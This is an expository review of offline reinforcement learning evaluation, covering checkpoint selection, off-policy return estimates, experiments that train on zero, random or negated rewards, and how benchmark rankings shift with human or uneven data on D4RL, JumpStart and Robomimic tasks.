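Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. As training proceeds, they usually save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, and run them in the simulator. A paper can report the score of the highest-scoring checkpoint or the last one. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint requires test runs, which count toward the online evaluation budget even if the researchers tune nothing else.

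Younis and colleagues used the best checkpoint for their Minari scores because TD3+BC, AWAC and CQL can diverge late in training on narrow datasets, in which case the final checkpoint understates the performance reached earlier. They warn against comparing these scores with last-checkpoint scores. Using the best checkpoint is reasonable for checking that the datasets work. But a user without a simulator would not foresee the collapse in performance and might deploy the collapsed policy, so the last-checkpoint score is more relevant to that user.

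Some papers report both the last and the best returns. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives them in separate D4RL tables. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) trains for 500,000 steps on D4RL and reports the last checkpoint, which it describes as standard practice. On OGBench, it averages the last three checkpoints, at 800,000, 900,000 and one million steps. Averaging reduces the effect of a single unusually good or bad checkpoint and doesn't favour the highest score.

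Even a fixed stopping point may depend on testing in the simulator. Omi and colleagues scored the final checkpoint, but they chose the length of training by running policies on a few HalfCheetah and AntMaze datasets and finding where the rewards levelled off. This relies on testing much less than picking a checkpoint for every run does, and they did not use most of their datasets to make the choice.

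### Estimating the return from the data alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from old records. If it were reliable, it would remove the need for test runs. The reweighting approach explained earlier does badly on long tasks because the variance of its estimates grows exponentially with the length of the episode (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025, *STITCH-OPE*).

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the weights by learning a value function for the finished policy $\pi$:

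$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

This is the Bellman update with the policy's own next action in place of the maximum. The estimated return is then the average value at the start of an episode. Without the maximum, the update doesn't systematically favour overestimated actions, but the policy may still choose a next action that is missing from the data. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy for the policies that differ most from the recorded behaviour, which are the ones a user would most want to check.

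Another approach is to train a model of the environment and run the policy inside it. Small prediction errors can compound over a long episode. If an error grew by 1 per cent per step, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Goli and colleagues reduce this problem by generating short pieces of behaviour and joining them end to end. They steer each piece towards actions the new policy would take and away from those typical of the data. On D4RL and other control tasks, this method gave substantially better estimates than earlier ones.

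DOPE, the main benchmark for such estimates, uses D4RL datasets for part of its tests. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policies evaluated in that part come from online training, which makes them less likely to resemble the recorded behaviour. DOPE's metrics include rank correlation, which measures how well an estimator ranks the policies, and regret@1, the return lost by deploying the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) identifies Energy-based Transition Models, which learn to simulate the environment, as the strongest earlier method on DOPE, well ahead of fitted Q-evaluation.

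An estimator can rank policies correctly but be dangerously wrong about their returns. Suppose it predicts returns of 3,300 and 3,000 for two hopper policies that actually earn 1,500 and 1,200. The user picks the better policy and expects the robot to run to the end of the episode, but it falls halfway through. In experiments by Paine and colleagues in 2020, fitted Q-evaluation could often rank policies usefully but substantially overestimated returns in several domains, as Fellows and colleagues point out. Researchers also typically tune its settings with online tests.

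Even the rankings are not always useful. On their energy, finance and industrial tasks, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared random selection of policies with three offline selection methods, including fitted Q-evaluation. No method was best in every case, and random selection was competitive when only a few policies could be tested. Choosing the policy whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well, perhaps because it avoided the worst failures.

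Fellows and colleagues report the most encouraging results on the walking robots. Their method, SOReL, fits several models to the data and trains a policy to do well across all of them. It estimates the policy's return as the median of the models' predictions, and the spread of those predictions indicates how far to trust the estimate. On standard MuJoCo datasets, its average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q-evaluation. Once the models were calibrated, the true return consistently fell within the predicted range. Methods tailored to these benchmarks can still produce policies that score higher.

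A companion method, TOReL, uses similar predictions to choose settings for existing algorithms such as IQL and ReBRAC. It did as well as the Clean Slate bandit or better, without running any test episodes. Tuning from data alone therefore works on some of these tasks, and predictions of returns have become a good deal more accurate since 2020. But all these estimates apply to the environment that produced the data. If a hopper's motor weakened after the data were collected, the estimate would stay the same even if the robot moved much worse.

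## Experiments that train on the wrong reward

A high score may not show that an algorithm has learned from the recorded rewards which behaviour is better. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that trained offline algorithms on meaningless or backwards rewards. Scores barely fell on several D4RL datasets and rose on a few.

### Zeros, random numbers and negated rewards

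Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. With the negated reward, a hopper loses about 3 points for every step of good hopping. They then scored the trained policies with the true reward, as usual.

The experiments tested five algorithms on fifteen datasets, with random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert levels for each of the three robots. Each score averages ten training runs of 50 episodes each. The experiments trained about 16,000 agents in total, including tuning runs and tasks from other suites.

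The five algorithms are CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two come from theoretical work on pessimism, and both train the value network towards the lowest estimates of the policy's value that still roughly fit the recorded rewards. The table gives ATAC's scores.

| Dataset | Average in data | BC | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
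| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d random | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
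| Walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
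| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The clearest case is hopper-medium, where all three wrong rewards led to better results than the true one. The recorded agent falls after 457 steps on average. With zero rewards, ATAC's policies hop at about the same pace and almost never fall, lasting 999.7 of the 1,000 steps on average. With the true reward, they move slightly faster but last only 808 steps.

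On hopper-random, a policy trained on the wrong rewards also outperforms the recorded behavior, but it is much less useful. The recorded robot falls after 22 steps. ATAC's policy trained on negated rewards lasts 959 steps and earns almost exactly 1 point per step, which is what a hopper earns for standing still. It has learned to balance from very poor data, but it doesn't move forward.

The medium-replay data give weaker results, though ATAC still scores far above behaviour cloning. The data include many ways of staying upright, and a wrong reward can favour a bad one. Hoppers trained with PSPI on negated rewards stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every run and scored 31.0, very close to the score for standing still. Standing still is close to the best policy for a hopper that must not fall and is penalised for moving forward.

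HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, and training with the wrong rewards there mostly produces scores close to those of imitation, but much lower ones on the medium-expert data. With negated rewards, ATAC scores 41.0 on that data, almost the same as the 41.4 it gets from medium data alone, so it has apparently copied the slower of the two recorded agents. Walker2d shows the same pattern, with 72.7 on both datasets. The expert datasets contain only one agent to copy, and ATAC does well on them with any reward.

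### The missing falls

Besides changing the rewards, the researchers deleted the last transition before each fall from the wrong-reward datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. They did this partly because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the state after a fall, and partly because a Bellman update counts the future after a fall as zero. With negated rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever at −3 points per step is worth −300, so if the data included falls, the best policy would be to fall over immediately.

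Li and colleagues also trained on the true rewards with the falls deleted, to separate the effects of the two changes. The walker2d-medium scores show how much deleting the falls matters for some algorithms.

| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
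| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

CQL fails with every wrong reward, but it also fails with the true reward once the falls are deleted, so its failure is weak evidence that it is sensitive to rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without any final states. Deleting the falls also raised ATAC's true-reward score on hopper-random from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion accounts for at least half of the apparent benefit of wrong rewards on that dataset.

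Decision Transformer ignores the end-of-episode flags, so it needed no such test. Its scores barely change with the reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, for example, it scored 78.8 with the true reward and 81.1 with every reward set to zero. This may be because it predicts recorded actions and never explicitly maximises a return. Its insensitivity to the reward protects it from a bad one but also limits what it can gain from a good one.

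The true reward also influenced the results through tuning. For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings for each algorithm and kept the one with the highest true return in the simulator. On eight of the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the setting chosen for ATAC was more pessimistic with negated rewards than with true ones, and on the other two it was the same. A user with only the wrong rewards would not know to make this adjustment.

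The tuning was also noisy, because it used only two runs per setting. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs but 58.8 in the ten new runs. ATAC and PSPI start with 100,000 steps of behaviour cloning, and the experiments don't show how much of their robustness comes from that.

### Why staying within the data can look like success

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world where an agent must reach a key without touching lava. The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it takes the same route into the lava. Recording stops at the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the episode ends at step 20.

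Behaviour cloning copies the more common route and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic method that stores a separate value for every state, action and time step, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

In this example, all rewards are zero. PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives any action missing from the data a very low default value, which is −1 leaving out an extra penalty that the example doesn't need.

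- The recordings contain no actions after the lava, so every action there has the default value, and the lava route is worth −1.
- The route to the key has recorded actions all the way to step 20. Each earns a reward of 0, so the route is worth 0.
- Where the two routes separate, PEVI compares 0 with −1 and heads for the key.

The rewards did not affect the result in this example, because PEVI selects the longer recording, which happens to be the successful one. Negating the rewards makes this harder because the lava then gives 1 point, so Li and colleagues lowered the default value enough to outweigh it.

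For this to work, the algorithm must avoid actions that lead out of the data, even many steps later, a tendency Li and colleagues call a "survival instinct". The dataset must also have a length bias, meaning that the longer episodes are the better ones. In the hopper data, a fall ends the episode early, so a policy that stays within the data for 1,000 steps has to stay upright. Behaviour cloning has no survival instinct, because it copies whatever action is common in each state, even one that later leads out of the data.

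The way success is recorded can create length bias. In Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm manipulation tasks, Li and colleagues ended each episode when the arm succeeded and marked the final state as terminal. This makes success equivalent to staying at the goal forever, while failed attempts run out of time after 500 steps. ATAC and PSPI trained on wrong rewards then usually matched or beat behaviour cloning. On a peg-insertion task, behaviour cloning succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and ATAC with negated rewards succeeded 92 per cent of the time. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps, and the bias generally disappears.

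### The theorem

The theory has two parts. In the first, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the recorded reward $\tilde r$, whether or not that reward is correct. The function $c$ is 1 for state-action pairs outside the data support and 0 for those inside it, so $V_c^{\pi}$ is zero only if the policy never leaves the support. The policy therefore maximises the recorded reward, but only among behaviours that the data cover.

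In the proof, rewards are known only inside the data, and a pessimistic algorithm has to do well whatever they are outside it. They could be large negative numbers, which would amount to a heavy penalty for leaving the data. If leaving could gain at most 50 points and the penalty were 1,000, a policy that left in more than 5 per cent of episodes would lose on balance.

Li and colleagues show that versions of ATAC, PSPI, MOReL, MOPO and several other algorithms have this property when their settings are pessimistic enough. They do not show it for IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

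The second part is an assumption about the data, and it does most of the work. It requires every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem to be nearly optimal under the true reward as well. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. If the worst such policy falls short of the best possible return by $\varepsilon$, the learned policy falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ plus an error that shrinks with more data and greater pessimism. The theorem also assumes that:

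- the data cover everything the best policy would do;
- the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1;
- leaving the data very slightly can't produce a sudden jump in recorded reward;
- training actually finds the policy that the mathematics describes.

Li and colleagues conclude that offline RL is "doubly robust", because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias. In the extreme case, where an optimal policy collected the data, an agent can stay within them only by following that policy, so it can succeed with any reward. But if even a good expert occasionally takes a terrible action, the condition can fail, because the data then cover that action.

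The theorem also helps explain the hopper results. The medium agent always hops, so its data contain few ways to survive without moving forward, and ATAC scores 91.5 even when trained on negated rewards. The medium-replay data include slower and clumsier ways of staying up, so ATAC scores only 48.1 with the same rewards. Researchers usually want varied data because they allow a better policy, but when the reward is wrong, varied data also allow the algorithm to learn a wider range of bad policies.

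### How far "intrinsically safe" goes

A corollary of the theorem is that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever the reward labels. Li and colleagues describe offline RL as "intrinsically safe" under these conditions.

The experiments partly support this. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI usually kept Hopper and Walker2d upright much longer than the recorded agents did. On walker2d-medium-replay, for example, the recorded robot stayed up for 276 steps on average, and the robot ATAC trained with zero rewards stayed up for 968. But the walkers that ATAC trained on random behaviour fell within about 230 steps on average. The corollary may not apply to them, because such data may not contain any way to stay up. The hopper that IQL trained on hopper-medium-replay with random rewards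 lasted only 22 steps, so the claim doesn't hold for every offline algorithm.

The "high probability" in the corollary is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem bounds a discounted measure of leaving the data, in which late departures count for very little. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the locomotion experiments, a policy certain to leave at step 500 would score 0.99⁵⁰⁰ on this measure, or about 0.7 per cent. A hopper could therefore fall halfway through every episode and still come close to satisfying the bound. The paper also has a version of the theorem for episodes of fixed length.

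The theorem assumes that actions have the same effects when the policy is deployed as they had in the recorded data. Suppose a certain push kept the hopper balanced in the data, and the hopper's motor then weakens. The data still cover both the state and the push, so training doesn't steer the policy away from them, but the push now makes the hopper fall. The proof doesn't limit how often this can happen.

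The corollary assumes that the data contain only safe states. Li and colleagues point out that the people who recorded the data need not have acted safely, because users can filter out the unsafe states. But filtering requires a label or rule that identifies danger. The simulator has one for falls, which the researchers used to delete those transitions. A hospital that failed to record a side effect could not filter it out, and a pessimistic learner would treat the treatments that caused it as familiar and therefore acceptable. Li and colleagues also tested the corollary on datasets with explicit labels for unsafe events, with mixed results.

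Length bias can also favour worse outcomes. In hospital records, for instance, the sickest patients stay longest. A pessimistic learner that treats discharge as the end of the data will favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They add that offline RL can pick up racial or gender biases from its data, and that changing the reward labels can't easily correct them.

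### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check, to show how much of a score comes from the data. They combine the results into one number:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^{*}}{\max\left(J^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)}$$

$J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. If the best return on a dataset were 100 and the worst of the three policies earned 80, the estimate would be 100/(100 − 80) = 5. If the worst policy earned 20, the estimate would be 100/(100 − 20) = 1.25. A worst return of zero gives 1, and a worst return equal to the best gives infinity.

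With ATAC's scores from the table and 100 as the best possible score, the estimate is about 12 for hopper-medium, 3.7 for walker2d-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium. It is only 1.2 for hopper-random, because a hopper that balances in place still earns far less than the best possible return.

The number depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. For walker2d-medium, it is 1.01 instead of 3.7 when calculated from CQL's scores, mostly because of the deleted falls. Calculating it also requires running policies in the environment and scoring them with the true reward, so it is useful for people who design benchmarks but not for someone who has only a dataset.

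Training on the wrong reward can show benchmark designers which datasets test whether an algorithm uses rewards. In the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, behaviour cloning scored 55.7 on hopper-medium and the best algorithm scored 101.8. ATAC scored 94.0 on the same dataset without any reward information, so most of that gap could arise without learning from rewards. On halfcheetah-medium, the best algorithm scored 72.8, while no algorithm trained on a wrong reward exceeded 43.5, so a high score there is much better evidence that an algorithm has used the rewards.

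### The mazes, and an earlier discovery

Shin, Dragan and Brown had already reported the problem in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an early version of *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They wanted to learn rewards from people by asking them to choose the better of two recorded clips. To test this, they needed tasks on which a good reward matters, and many D4RL tasks turned out to be unsuitable.

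These experiments replaced every reward with zero or the dataset's average reward. The table gives some of the returns for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those followed by higher returns.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zeros | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
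| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

In the ball mazes, a policy trained without the true reward does about as well as a random one. The data is one long recording of the ball moving between randomly chosen goals, so no episode is cut short by failure and the data doesn't favour the test goal. A policy that stays within the data could leave the ball anywhere in the maze, so high scores in these mazes depend on the reward in a way that scores on hopper-medium do not.

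Neither paper reports results for the ant mazes. Solving the fixed-goal version would probably require little reward information, because behaviour cloning almost always succeeds on Minari's rebuilt data.

The hopper-random row shows a second way episode length can replace a reward. When every reward is zero, AWR weights all actions equally, and Shin and colleagues prove that it becomes behaviour cloning. With a constant positive reward, an action followed by 100 more steps gets a higher return than one followed by 10, so AWR favours actions after which the episode lasted longer. This was enough to match its performance with the true reward. It doesn't require pessimism about unseen actions, but the recordings must stop when the robot falls. With a constant negative reward, AWR would favour actions after which the episode ended sooner.

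Shin and colleagues also conclude that expert data make rewards unnecessary, but their scores are poor evidence for this. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR earned 467.8 with the true reward and 511.1 with the average reward, while the reference agent earns about 12,000. Both policies failed, so we can learn little from their similar scores. Li and colleagues provide better evidence, since their agents reached expert level on the same kind of data.

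In one of the new maze tasks, Shin and colleagues marked a region in the middle of the maze that the ball should avoid, although the recorded journeys crossed it. A reward learned from 25 comparisons of clips led to a policy that took a longer route around the region. Pessimism alone could not have provided this safety, because the data covered the region well.

### What later studies found

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment by Li and colleagues, but several later papers have found the same effect. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains a controller partly on reward labels that represent patients' preferences, and tests the effect of reversing some of them. Performance dropped significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper tentatively attributes this to pessimism and considers it good for safety. That is reasonable if the recorded treatment was sound,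 but if it was not, the same insensitivity to the labels would make the treatment harder to correct.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) studies a car that has to brake for pedestrians who may be hidden from view. Simple reward labels with little information were enough in easy situations, but the car needed meaningful rewards in complex ones. A mistake would matter most when a pedestrian is hidden, so good results in easy situations would be a poor reason to ignore the reward.

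Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences have changed their tests in response. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses newly collected datasets instead of relying on D4RL, citing the high scores that agents can get on D4RL when trained on wrong rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) follows Shin and colleagues in reporting two reference scores for every task, one from training on the true reward and one from training with every reward set to zero. When the two are close, a high score from training on a learned reward is little evidence that the learned reward is good.

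## Whether results carry over to realistic non-expert data

The wrong-reward experiments changed the reward labels, but the movements still came from agents trained on the benchmark's task. Records from a hospital, a warehouse or a fleet of cars differ from this data in several ways at once. Many people produce them, with varying skill and habits, often while doing a different task from the learner's. Rewards are rare, or someone adds them later and gets some wrong. Some situations never come up, and sensors lose or garble readings. Here, distribution shift means this change in the source of the training data, while the test environment stays the same.

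People's actions, like those of the controller in D4RL's mazes, depend on things that the recorded state leaves out. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021) gives an operator's past actions and the control device as examples. If an operator steering a robot arm always pauses for a second above a can before gripping it, a policy given only the current state cannot determine when the second has passed. The agents that produced D4RL's locomotion data don't cause this problem, because they chose each action from the current state alone.

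### One constraint for every state

*Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses driving to explain why heteroskedastic data, in which behaviour varies much more in some states than in others, are hard to learn from. Drivers behave almost identically at a red light but very differently when merging onto a motorway, where some are quick and safe and others hesitate or cut in. A good learner would copy the best merging in the data and would not experiment at red lights.

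They built a small grid maze with the same property. The recorded agent always heads for the goal in the narrow hallways, but in the wide rooms, where wandering is harmless, it moves away from the exit 80 per cent of the time. CQL and AWR both failed to reach the goal at every constraint strength the researchers tried. The learned policy copied the aimless movement in the rooms when the constraint was strong, and hit the walls in the hallways when the constraint was weak.

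An invented example shows why no setting works. Suppose a learner maximises estimated value minus $\alpha D$, where $\alpha$ sets the constraint's strength and $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. Under the measure Singh and colleagues use for CQL, $D = 1/p - 1$ for a policy that always takes an action with recorded frequency $p$.

- In a room, 80 per cent of the recorded actions lead away from the exit and 5 per cent lead towards it. Heading for the exit is worth 3 points more, but it raises $D$ from 0.25 to 19. The policy does it only if $\alpha$ is below 0.16.
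- In a hallway, 98 per cent of the recorded actions go forward and 2 per cent hit the wall. The network wrongly values hitting the wall at 10 points more than going forward. Hitting the wall raises $D$ from 0.02 to 49, so the policy resists the error only if $\alpha$ is above 0.20.

Some value of $\alpha$ would suit each state on its own, but no single value suits both. A rule that allowed only actions making up at least 4 per cent of the recordings would work in both states. Researchers call this a support constraint because it only requires the policy to stay within the data support, not to match the recorded frequencies.

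Singh and colleagues approximate such a rule in ReDS, a variant of CQL. Ordinary CQL raises the values of recorded actions, including common bad ones. ReDS trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated value, and also pushes their values down. It reached the goal in the grid maze 80 per cent of the time. A support constraint still relies on value estimates to choose among the allowed actions. If 5 per cent of the recorded hallway actions had hit the wall, the rule in the example would have allowed that too.

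This problem matters for safety because people often act most alike in situations where mistakes are most dangerous, such as at a red light. Loosening the constraint that keeps a policy close to the data, in order to improve its average score, also gives the policy more freedom to depart from what people do in those situations.

### Measuring the unevenness

Singh and colleagues define a quantity called *differential concentrability*, which measures how unevenly a policy departs from the recorded behaviour:

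$$C_{\text{diff}}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1, s_2 \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are states drawn at random from those policy $\pi$ visits, $D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)$ is the divergence between $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is that state's share of the dataset.

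Suppose there are two states, each making up half the data and half the policy's visits. If the divergence is 8 in one and 0 in the other, the two square roots are 4 and 0. Half of all random pairs contain both states, so the result is 16/2 = 8. If the divergence is 8 in both states, the result is 0, although the policy is further from the data overall. A single constraint strength can handle a large departure from the data if the departure is equally large in every state.

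Their theorem concerns a user who limits how much worse the new policy may be than the behaviour policy. A larger $C_{\text{diff}}$ requires a stronger constraint to guarantee that limit, which leaves less room for improvement. Because the proof starts from an existing safety guarantee for CQL-style methods, it shows only how much improvement that guarantee can certify. A policy trained with a weaker constraint might still do well.

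They conclude that standard D4RL data are much less heteroskedastic than realistic data, but they measured only ant-maze datasets. They used a simpler quantity than the formula because $\mu(s)$ is hard to estimate when states are continuous. They trained one policy with CQL and calculated the standard deviation of its divergence across the states in the data. The standard deviation was 2 for both the play and the diverse datasets, and the largest divergence was 13.

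For the walking robots, the argument is that SAC controls how random its actions are, so the recorded behaviour should be about equally varied in every state. But SAC usually controls only the average randomness across states, so some states can still have more varied actions than others. The claim is plausible for the locomotion data, but this argument doesn't establish it.

### Mazes with uneven noise and bias

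To test algorithms on less even data, Singh and colleagues recorded new datasets in D4RL's medium and large ant mazes. They used D4RL's controller but altered its actions before the ant carried them out. In the *noisy* datasets, they added random noise that varied in size with the ant's position. In the *biased* datasets, they also shifted the actions in a fixed direction that differed between parts of the maze. The standard deviation of the divergence rose from 2 to 18 in the noisy data and to 9 in the biased data, with largest values of 253 and 31, respectively.

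The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the ant reached the goal. BEAR and ReDS are both designed to impose a support constraint, and Singh and colleagues classify EDAC the same way.

| Dataset | EDAC | BEAR | IQL | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 0 | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium, biased | 0 | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large, noisy | 0 | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Large, biased | 0 | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

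ReDS improves on CQL by 18 and 11 points on the noisy data, which are the most uneven, and shows no consistent advantage on the biased data. Each score averages three training runs and uses the best checkpoint, so the differences on the biased data are weak evidence.

EDAC had the highest average on the usual nine locomotion datasets in the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, yet it never reaches the goal here. A locomotion ranking therefore does not necessarily hold for other tasks. The result is weaker evidence about heteroskedasticity, because EDAC may fail in these mazes even without added noise.

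The other columns also lack scores for the same code on unaltered mazes, so the comparison can't show how much the noise and bias lowered performance. Older results can't replace those scores, because CQL scored about 15 on D4RL's large mazes in 2020, well below its scores on the altered ones.

Camera-based tasks with a simulated robot arm support the explanation better, because they vary in how uneven the data are. The data come from a script that grasps objects competently but usually puts them in the wrong place. On an easy sorting task with fairly even data, CQL and ReDS succeed about equally often, at 31.2 and 31.4 per cent. On a harder version with much more uneven data, CQL succeeds 6.1 per cent of the time and ReDS 23.1 per cent. On a pick-and-place task, the script succeeds about 4 per cent of the time, CQL 6.5 per cent and ReDS 15.1 per cent. Both methods outperform the script,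 but even ReDS fails about 85 per cent of the time, which is too often for practical use.

These experiments all alter actions, while Li and colleagues altered rewards. Neither set of experiments corrupts the recorded states, as a faulty sensor would, and corrupted states could do a different kind of damage. For example, if an angle sensor sometimes reads zero, the Bellman update can link the value of a steady hopper to that of a falling one.

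### Whether rankings survive a change of data source

JumpStart's datasets come from several kinds of source, so Omi and colleagues could rank their ten algorithms separately for each kind. A "cloned" dataset comes at least partly from a policy trained by behaviour cloning.

| Source of the data | Datasets | Highest-ranked algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted planners | 8 | BCQ |
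| People | 7 | ACT |
| Planners combined with trained agents | 6 | ACT |
| Cloned policies | 4 | Decision Transformer |

They again measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. Over the ten pairs of sources, tau averaged 0.173 when they ranked algorithms by interquartile mean and 0.164 when they ranked by optimality gap. Individual pairs ranged from −0.16 to 0.60. Some disagreement is inevitable with such small groups, so they also divided the datasets at random into groups of the same sizes. Rankings from these random groups had a tau of about 0.26.

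The difference between a tau of 0.17 and one of 0.26 is modest. At 0.17, two rankings put about 26 of the 45 pairs of algorithms in the same order, compared with about 28 at 0.26. Most of the disagreement between sources would therefore appear between any groups this small.

The source of the data is also hard to separate from the task. JumpStart's six ant-maze datasets are almost certainly the same as its six from planners combined with trained agents, because the counts match and ACT leads in both groups. Its eight ball-maze datasets are almost certainly its eight scripted ones, because those counts also match and BCQ leads in both. The seven human datasets are probably the three from the kitchen robot and four of the twelve from the robot hand. Low agreement between human and scripted data may therefore reflect the difference between kitchens and mazes as much as the difference between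 people and scripts.

The results show that a method's ranking on the MuJoCo robots poorly predicts its ranking on the human datasets. IQL leads on data from trained agents, but IQL and ReBRAC are much less competitive on human data. The two leading methods on human data, ACT and VQ-BeT, are forms of imitation learning.

### The same task recorded by agents and by people

Robomimic, the benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021, allows a cleaner comparison because it holds the task fixed. In one task, a simulated arm moves a drinks can into a bin. The researchers recorded it in three ways:

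- They trained an agent by reinforcement learning and recorded 300 episodes from each of several stages of training, much as D4RL mixes skill levels.
- One experienced person steered the arm remotely for 200 demonstrations.
- Six people gave 50 demonstrations each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

The harder tasks have only human demonstrations, because the reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't solve them. In Square, the arm fits a square nut over a rod, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. The reward indicates only whether the robot completed the task. The table gives success rates in per cent, again from the best checkpoint of each of three runs. "BC with memory" is behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, which can use earlier observations.

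| Task and data | BC | BC with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, trained agents | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can, six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, one person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square, six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Transport, one person | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Transport, six people | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

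On the can task, BCQ beats behaviour cloning by 11 points with data from trained agents but loses to it by 23 points with data from six people. This is direct evidence that an advantage on agent data can reverse on human data. The use of human data doesn't explain CQL's failure, because CQL does even worse on the agent data.

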